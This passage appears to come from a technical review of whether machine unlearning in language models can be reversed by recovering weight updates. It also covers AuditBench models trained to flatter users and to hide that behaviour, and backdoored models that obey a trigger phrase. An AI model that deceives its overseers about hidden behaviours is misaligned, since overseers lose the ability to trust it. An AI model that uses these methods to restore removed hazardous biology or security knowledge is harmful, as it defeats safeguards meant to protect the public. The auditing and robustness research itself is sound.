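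A flag shows that the text activates a direction that unlearning changed, which would also happen if unlearning had deleted the knowledge. To test whether the knowledge could be recovered, Zhong and Raghunathan projected the flagged directions out of the activations before the next layer received them. This removes more than projecting them out of one weight matrix would, because the activations also contain the output of all earlier layers. The table gives the RMU model's percentage scores on multiple-choice questions.

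| Zephyr model | Biology | Computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Directions removed, 0.9 per cent false alarms | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 |
| Directions removed, 8.5 per cent false alarms | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 |

In the last row, the model regained 77 per cent of the points it had lost on biology and 39 per cent of those it had lost on computer security. These figures are shares of the loss, although the paper describes them as shares of the original performance. General knowledge hardly changed, so the gain didn't reduce other abilities.

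The model ran unchanged on any question that WeightWatch did not flag, which may explain part of the shortfall. Recovery rose sharply when WeightWatch flagged more text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) suggests another explanation. Arditi and Chughtai had earlier removed a single direction from an RMU model's activations, which made the model coherent again and restored much of the knowledge, but not all of it. They infer that a deeper mechanism makes the rest inaccessible. They needed examples of hazardous text to find the direction. WeightWatch had comparable success without such examples, but it needed the original weights.

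The Harry Potter model was the easier of the two to detect but the hardest to recover. Before the flagged directions were removed, its answer to a question about Aragog, a giant spider in the books, placed him in a story called "Harry Huggins". After they were removed, it correctly named the Harry Potter series and described a giant spider, but it credited the books to R. L. Stine and put the spider on an invented planet. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that fine-tuning on altered facts had changed the model's beliefs.

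I think this reading goes beyond the evidence. The paper gives an example of the failure but no recovery score, and full subtraction would have restored this model as perfectly as any other. The failure shows that removing the flagged directions was not enough. The fine-tuning had taught the model false answers, and if these were spread over more than 20 directions per matrix, projection would have left some of them in place. Projection may also have removed something that the true answers needed. Truncated subtraction at several values of k could separate these explanations, because it leaves the original weights' contribution alone. If accuracy rose only slowly as k increased, the false answers would be spread widely. A sharp rise at a small k would mean that projection had removed something the true answers needed.

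### Truncated subtraction after accidental forgetting

The closest thing to a full test of truncated subtraction comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where a model loses old facts as a side effect of learning new ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. At various points in training, they computed the weight delta for each of 112 matrices, subtracted the delta's largest piece from the matrix, and tested the model on 422 old facts. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-1 matrix of the same norm instead.

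The new facts concerned either invented people or real products. Accuracy on the old facts was 87 per cent before fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with "as trained → top piece subtracted" in each cell:

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 → 77 | 3 → 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 → 70 | 90 → 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 → 88 | 46 → 25 |
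| Real products | 400 | 55 → 79 | 100 → 66 |

The random control left accuracy on the old facts unchanged in every row.

The piece they subtracted held only about 15 per cent of a typical delta's sum of squares, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 7. These deltas were therefore far from rank 1, unlike LUNAR's. Yet in the first row, subtracting one piece per matrix undid 83 per cent of the loss. A weight delta can evidently have many directions even when one of them causes most of the loss.

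In this case, the subtraction seems unlikely to have copied the old facts back in. About 200 facts with many different answers returned in the first row, even though the correction to each matrix could change that matrix's output along only one direction.

Palit and colleagues explain the result with a small model of memory in which the input for each question is

x = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e.

The unit vector μ is common to all questions, e is a random unit vector specific to one question, and α sets how much the questions share. As with the French and Spanish capitals earlier, a training step on a new question x_b also shifts the output for an old question x_a, in proportion to the overlap x_bᵀx_a. In a high-dimensional space the specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so x_bᵀx_a is close to α for every pair of different questions. If the new questions have similar gradients, all the old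 outputs shift by about the same amount in the same direction. The new answers then outrank the old ones, but the differences among the old outputs remain. This common shift has rank 1, so subtracting the top piece removes most of it.

The specific parts add small shifts that differ from fact to fact and build up over time, and subtracting one piece doesn't repair them. In a small transformer trained from scratch, the effect of subtracting the top piece had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the common shift when old-fact accuracy was at its lowest, but 0.49 after 1,200 steps. Truncated subtraction may therefore work best on short runs, such as those typical of unlearning.

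Deliberate unlearning could be harder to undo because an unlearning loss trains on the forgotten facts themselves. Palit and colleagues never trained on the old facts, so training affected those facts mainly through what the old questions shared with the new ones. In unlearning, the overlap of a question with itself is 1, not α, so each step also changes that question's output directly. Their experiment can't show how much of this question-specific change remains after the top pieces are removed, which is what matters for unlearning.

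Size is also not the only way to choose what to subtract. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained three kinds of network on four tasks in a row: a robot controller, an image classifier and GPT-2. They took the SVD of the trained weights instead of the delta and picked out the directions whose singular values lay outside the range expected from noise. They then removed the part of the latest weight change that involved these directions. With P_U and P_V as the projections onto the chosen output and input directions, that part is

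ΔW − (I − P_U)·ΔW·(I − P_V).

Removing that part from a later task's weight change improved performance on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. Removing the part that involved an equal number of randomly chosen noise-like directions restored far less performance. The advantage generally remained when Kallel and colleagues rescaled the two removals to the same norm, so the size of the removal doesn't fully explain it. In an unlearned model, the parts of ΔW that hide the knowledge might likewise be easier to find from the structure of W than from the largest singular values of ΔW.

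TOFU would make a direct test on unlearned models straightforward. The experimenter would train one model to forget the same authors with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU separately, then plot accuracy on the forget set against k for each method. The controls would be random pieces of the same norm and a model that never saw those authors. That model's delta from the original contains the missing facts, so its curve shows how fast subtraction alone can copy knowledge back in. If NPO's curve rose much faster, the knowledge must have been there already. Projecting out the same directions would check the result without adding anything from W.

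### Separating a hidden behaviour from the training that hides it

In *AuditBench*, a paper on auditing, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users. They implanted the behaviour with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, froze that adapter, trained a second one that taught the model not to admit to the behaviour, and added the two together.

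To implant the behaviour, they trained some models on 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which the model had shown it, and others on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes rank truncation to uncover hidden behaviours. The auditor subtracts the public model's weights from the finished model's, keeps only the largest component of the difference in each matrix, and adds it to the public model. The auditor hopes that this component holds the implanted behaviour and that the smaller ones hold the training that hides it.

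In tests of the method, the truncated model answered 15 general questions about itself. A separate AI investigator read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The test counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents, but 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on conversations.

Differences in the stable rank of the weight deltas may explain the gap. In one example model trained on documents, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Values that low were less common in models trained on conversations, so the behaviour may have been spread over more components.

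Another, simpler explanation is that the test relies on the model describing its own behaviour, and documents describe that behaviour in words, while conversations only show it. Before they were trained to hide the behaviour, models trained on documents admitted to it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for models trained on conversations. Even if the hiding were completely removed, the models trained on conversations would still rarely admit to the behaviour.

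SVD may not separate two rounds of training in this way. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors. If the behaviour's update is 3·aaᵀ and the hiding update is 2·bbᵀ, the SVD of their sum has those two updates as its components, and truncation to rank 1 keeps the behaviour and drops the hiding. If the hiding update is instead 2·baᵀ, it responds to the same input as the behaviour's update, and the sum is (3a + 2b)aᵀ. This sum has rank 1, so truncation cannot separate the two updates. The experimenters also tried a model with 52 implanted biases, whose deltas had higher stable ranks. The investigator identified none of the biases at rank 1, and at ranks 2 and 3 it identified three.

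These results are only an analogy for unlearning, because the hidden information is in a different place. In AuditBench, the public model never had the behaviour, so ΔW contains both the behaviour and its concealment, and the auditor keeps the top piece of ΔW. In an unlearned model, the knowledge is in the original weights W, and ΔW contains only the change meant to remove it. Keeping the top piece would therefore keep the forgetting, so the recovery test has to subtract it.

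The analogy is much closer when fine-tuning taught the model the facts that unlearning later targeted, as in TOFU and PISTOL. Suppose someone has the unlearned model and the public model from before fine-tuning, but not the version in between. The difference between their weights combines the changes from learning and unlearning. Subtracting all of it would remove the facts along with the forgetting, so the trivial reversal no longer works. Rank truncation might still separate the two changes if learning produced larger components than unlearning. Developers create this situation when they fine-tune a public model on private data and then unlearn part of that data, and the AuditBench results are a reason to test truncation there.

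## Finding the unlearning update without the original weights

Computing the unlearning update ΔW = W′ − W requires the original weights W. A developer can withhold W by unlearning a model before its first release and publishing only the resulting weights W′. Anyone who wants to reverse the unlearning by subtracting ΔW then has to work out ΔW from W′, which is equivalent to finding W because W = W′ − ΔW.

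The original weights of research models are usually available. For example, both the original Zephyr and its RMU version are public. Experimenters can therefore use such models to test a method, by searching for ΔW without looking at the original weights and then using those weights to check the answer.

### Why one set of weights is not enough

Suppose we know that ΔW has rank at most r, because the developer used a rank-r adapter. W′ and this rank limit still don't determine the original weights. For any matrix M of rank at most r, the original could have been W′ − M, since adding M to it gives W′. Each choice of M gives a different original.

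Here is a published matrix with two possible originals, assuming a rank-1 change:

```
published      first original     second original
[ 10  0 ]      [ 4  0 ]           [ 1  6 ]
[  0  5 ]      [ 0  5 ]           [ 6  1 ]
```

The change from the first original has rows (6, 0) and (0, 0), and the change from the second has rows (9, −6) and (−6, 4). Both changes have rank 1. M could even be 0, which would mean the matrix was never changed.

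For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 M has 8,191 independent numbers and a rank-8 M has 65,472, compared with 16.8 million for an unrestricted change. Even so, W′ alone isn't enough to determine any of M's numbers. The missing information has to come from other models with the same original weights, from knowledge of what trained weights normally look like, or from the model's behaviour.

### Several models from one original

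Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, used other models. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, takes n models that different people or companies have adapted from the same hidden original with LoRA, merging each adapter into the weights. For each matrix,

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ,

where Mᵢ has rank at most r. The method looks for the W and the low-rank changes that minimise

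‖W′₁ − W − M₁‖² + … + ‖W′ₙ − W − Mₙ‖².

The method starts with the average of the published matrices as its estimate of W, then alternates between two steps. First, it subtracts the current estimate from each published matrix and keeps the r largest SVD components of the difference as the estimate of Mᵢ. Then it subtracts each Mᵢ from its published matrix and averages the results to get a better estimate of W.

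A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the hidden W is a 3 by 3 diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 1, and each of three models has added 5 to a different entry:

| Model | Diagonal entries |
|---|---|
| First | 6, 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 6, 1 |
| Third | 1, 1, 6 |

The average is 2.67 in every position, an error of 1.67. The largest piece of each difference lies in the position that the model changed, so subtracting that piece removes most of the model's change. The error falls to 0.56 after one round and 0.19 after two, and it keeps shrinking by a factor of three each round.

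The first two models alone would not be enough, because an original with entries 6, 6 and 1 would also differ from each of them by a rank-1 change. The third model rules out that original because the two differ in all three positions.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with five adapters that users had shared on a public marketplace. The weight error in the table is the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over layers. The image difference measures how different the recovered model's pictures look from the original model's, with 0 for identical pictures.

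| Estimate of the original | Weight error | Image difference |
|---|---|---|
| One adapted model | −6.9 | 0.514 |
| Average of the five | −7.5 | 0.482 |
| Spectral DeTuning | −17.8 | 0.009 |

The paper describes this as almost three times better than the baselines, but that understates the improvement because the errors are logarithms. The typical squared error was about 20 billion times smaller than with averaging. Averaging recovers W only if the changes cancel out, and five of them didn't.

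The method also worked on Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One test used 12 adapters from ordinary instruction training, and another used 8 from training on people's preferences. In the second test, the recovered model's answers closely matched those from before the preference training only when all 8 adapters were available.

Horwitz and colleagues didn't need to know the ranks in advance. If two models come from the same original and their weight changes have ranks rᵢ and rⱼ, the difference between the models has rank at most rᵢ + rⱼ. By comparing enough pairs, the researchers found the correct ranks in every combination they tried. They could also identify an adapter they had mixed in from an older version of Stable Diffusion, because it differed from all the others by a full-rank matrix.

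### Whether unlearned releases would fit the method

No published work appears to have tested Spectral DeTuning on unlearned language models. Successive releases of such a model would meet the method's assumptions only in some cases. The main obstacle is any forgetting shared by all the releases.

Suppose that every release contains a shared change S as well as a change of its own, Nᵢ. Then

W′ᵢ = (W + S) + Nᵢ,

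so W + S explains the releases as well as W does, provided that each Nᵢ obeys the rank limit. If S is the part that hides the forgotten knowledge, the method could return an "original" that has already forgotten it.

Using a different random mask in each release doesn't necessarily remove this ambiguity. If each release masks the same question x with its own random vector uᵢ, the changes are uᵢxᵀ. For any vector w, the matrix W + wxᵀ is also a possible original, because the remaining changes, (uᵢ − w)xᵀ, still have rank 1. Spectral DeTuning would stay at its starting point, the average of the releases, because that already fits perfectly. With five releases, the error in this average would still be about 45 per cent as large as a single release's change.

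A developer might instead unlearn in stages, starting each release from the previous one. Subtracting consecutive releases then gives every later update exactly. But all the releases contain the first update, so comparing them can't reveal it. If the releases forget different things, there is little reason to recover W, because one release can still answer questions about what another has forgotten.

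The method would be most useful when every release has forgotten the same knowledge through weight changes in different directions. Separately trained LoRA adapters might meet this condition, since each starts with its own random input directions and a short training run may not move far from them. Nobody seems to have measured how much the resulting weight changes overlap. If they overlap little, releasing many such models carries a risk that releasing one does not.

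The method does not cover unlearning through full fine-tuning, because the exact rank of the resulting weight change is likely to be high. Horwitz and colleagues say that recovering the original weights of fully fine-tuned models is probably the hardest case, and they leave it as an open problem.

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) later tested Spectral DeTuning in *LoREnc*, a paper on preventing people from copying image generators. They removed the four largest SVD pieces from a model's weight matrices before release and supplied them through adapters that only authorised users could unlock. On Stable Diffusion, Spectral DeTuning's error stayed high even with a large collection of adapters. This fits the argument about shared changes, because the locked pieces were missing from everything an unauthorised user could compare.

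Hiding the original weights didn't fully protect the model's abilities, though. Ahn and colleagues also fine-tuned the damaged model on up to 100,000 images. Its score for matching pictures to captions had fallen from 0.267 to 0.118, and this training raised it to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Training can restore an ability without finding the original weights, just as relearning can restore forgotten answers.

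### Searching the published weights alone

When only W′ is available, the update might still stand out within it. Zhong and Raghunathan tried looking for it with a variation on WeightWatch, which normally monitors the top directions of ΔW. They monitored the top directions from the SVD of the published matrices instead.

They tested the variation on five language models with backdoors, meaning that a secret trigger phrase made the models comply with harmful requests. With the original weights subtracted, WeightWatch had flagged at least 98 per cent of the prompts containing the trigger in all five models, with under 2 per cent false alarms. Without subtraction, and with about 10 per cent false alarms, the results were very uneven:

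| Model | Prompts flagged (%) | Completed answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 41 | 45 |
| 4 | 6 | 43 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Flagging texts at random at this false-alarm rate would catch about 10 per cent of them, so the method did no better than chance on the first model and caught every text on the second. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the models' random initialisation caused the failures. The published weights don't show in advance whether the method will work.

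The size of the update may also matter. A piece of ΔW appears among the leading pieces of W′ only if it is large compared with what W already contains. In Xie and Alanwar's calculations, the updates from full fine-tuning were far below that size. An unlearning update kept small during training to protect the retain set would be especially hard to find this way.

These were also tests of detection in backdoored models, not of recovery, and the variation has no reported results on unlearned models.

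Intruder dimensions are singular vectors of W′, but identifying them requires the missing W, because they are defined by comparison with its singular vectors. In the two-by-two example, the leading singular vector of the published matrix is (1, 0). It is also a singular vector of the first possible original, so it is not an intruder if that was the true original. The second possible original has the singular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length one. The cosine similarity of (1, 0) with either is only 0.71, so with this original it would be an intruder at a threshold of 0.8.

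Other comparisons of singular vectors also require the original weights. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that the top singular directions of fine-tuned models were nearly perpendicular to those of the pretrained models. An isolated large singular value in W′ is visible without W, but ordinary training produces those too. The noise threshold that Abro and Tahir apply to ΔW wouldn't isolate the update in W′, because W′ also contains what the model learned in pretraining.

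Related models could show what normal weights look like. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic for detecting backdoors that needs only clean fine-tuned models from the same base. It also cites the conclusion of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection, that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and degrades significantly on large, complex ones. For unlearning, the reference set would be models derived from the same hidden original without any unlearning. But those models would still have the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, so a developer trying to keep it private would not release them.

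### Using the model's behaviour

The proof that W′ doesn't determine ΔW treats the weights only as numbers. Running the model adds information, because its outputs and activations show which texts the unlearning affects.

Without the original weights, it is easiest to detect that unlearning has taken place. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from original ones with over 90 per cent accuracy, even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten topic. For RMU, they found that the shift in activations on such prompts was not always visible in the final layer but did appear in an earlier one. The classifiers were trained on examples from both unlearned and original models, so someone with only one unlearned model would need examples from other models.

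Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that an adversary might also be able to infer which targets a developer chose to unlearn, even when the model no longer reveals the knowledge itself. That would itself be a privacy problem if, for example, the target were a person who had asked for deletion. But knowing that a model has undergone unlearning, and what the target was, is not enough to recover the weight change.

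Contrasts in behaviour have nevertheless located some single-direction edits without the original weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to raise biology accuracy after RMU from about 30 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. A separate experiment used it to raise first-attempt accuracy after LUNAR from about 5 to 45 per cent.

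Access to the original model allowed more complete recovery for RMU and LUNAR. RMU reached 64.9 per cent, level with the model before unlearning, and LUNAR reached 100 per cent. For RMU, working without the original also lowered general knowledge by 3 to 5 points, compared with almost no loss with it. For NPO, the original gave no clear advantage. Accuracy reached 42 to 49 per cent without it and 46 per cent with it, and general knowledge fell by at least 6 points either way.

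In the LUNAR experiment, the direction found from behaviour had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the top output direction of the real weight delta, ΔW. This didn't fully identify ΔW, which also has an input direction and a size. Projecting out the output direction requires neither, so partial recovery is possible even when the original weights are unknown.

The multiple-choice scores probably overstate how much usable knowledge returned. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* repeated the RMU test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with the original model available, and recovered 57 per cent of the lost biology accuracy. When the model had to explain answers that had changed after the intervention, only 40 per cent of the explanations in a small sample supported the correct choice. The rest contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. For answers that had been correct all along,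 63 per cent of the explanations supported the correct choice, so some of the incoherence came from the unlearned model itself.

### What makes an update easier to find

An edit confined to one layer and one direction is the easiest to locate. The LUNAR experiment didn't assume which of the 32 layers held the edit, and the right one stood out. In tests that used the original model, Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's biology accuracy to 56.7 per cent by removing one direction in a single layer. For NPO, which had trained the whole model, doing this in any single layer raised accuracy to no more than about 38 per cent.

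Having many sibling models also helps, as long as they all come from the same hidden original and their low-rank changes point in different directions. Adding more siblings helps little if the same knowledge was hidden in the same way in all of them.

An unlearning update is hardest for an outsider to identify when only one model is released and the update is spread over many layers and directions. The outsider has no other model to compare it with, no single direction accounts for the forgetting, and the published weights could have come from countless possible originals. The knowledge can still be relearned, because relearning requires neither W nor ΔW. In the same study, fine-tuning on ten texts from outside the forget set brought RMU's biology accuracy back to 61.6 per cent and NPO's to 52.7 per cent.
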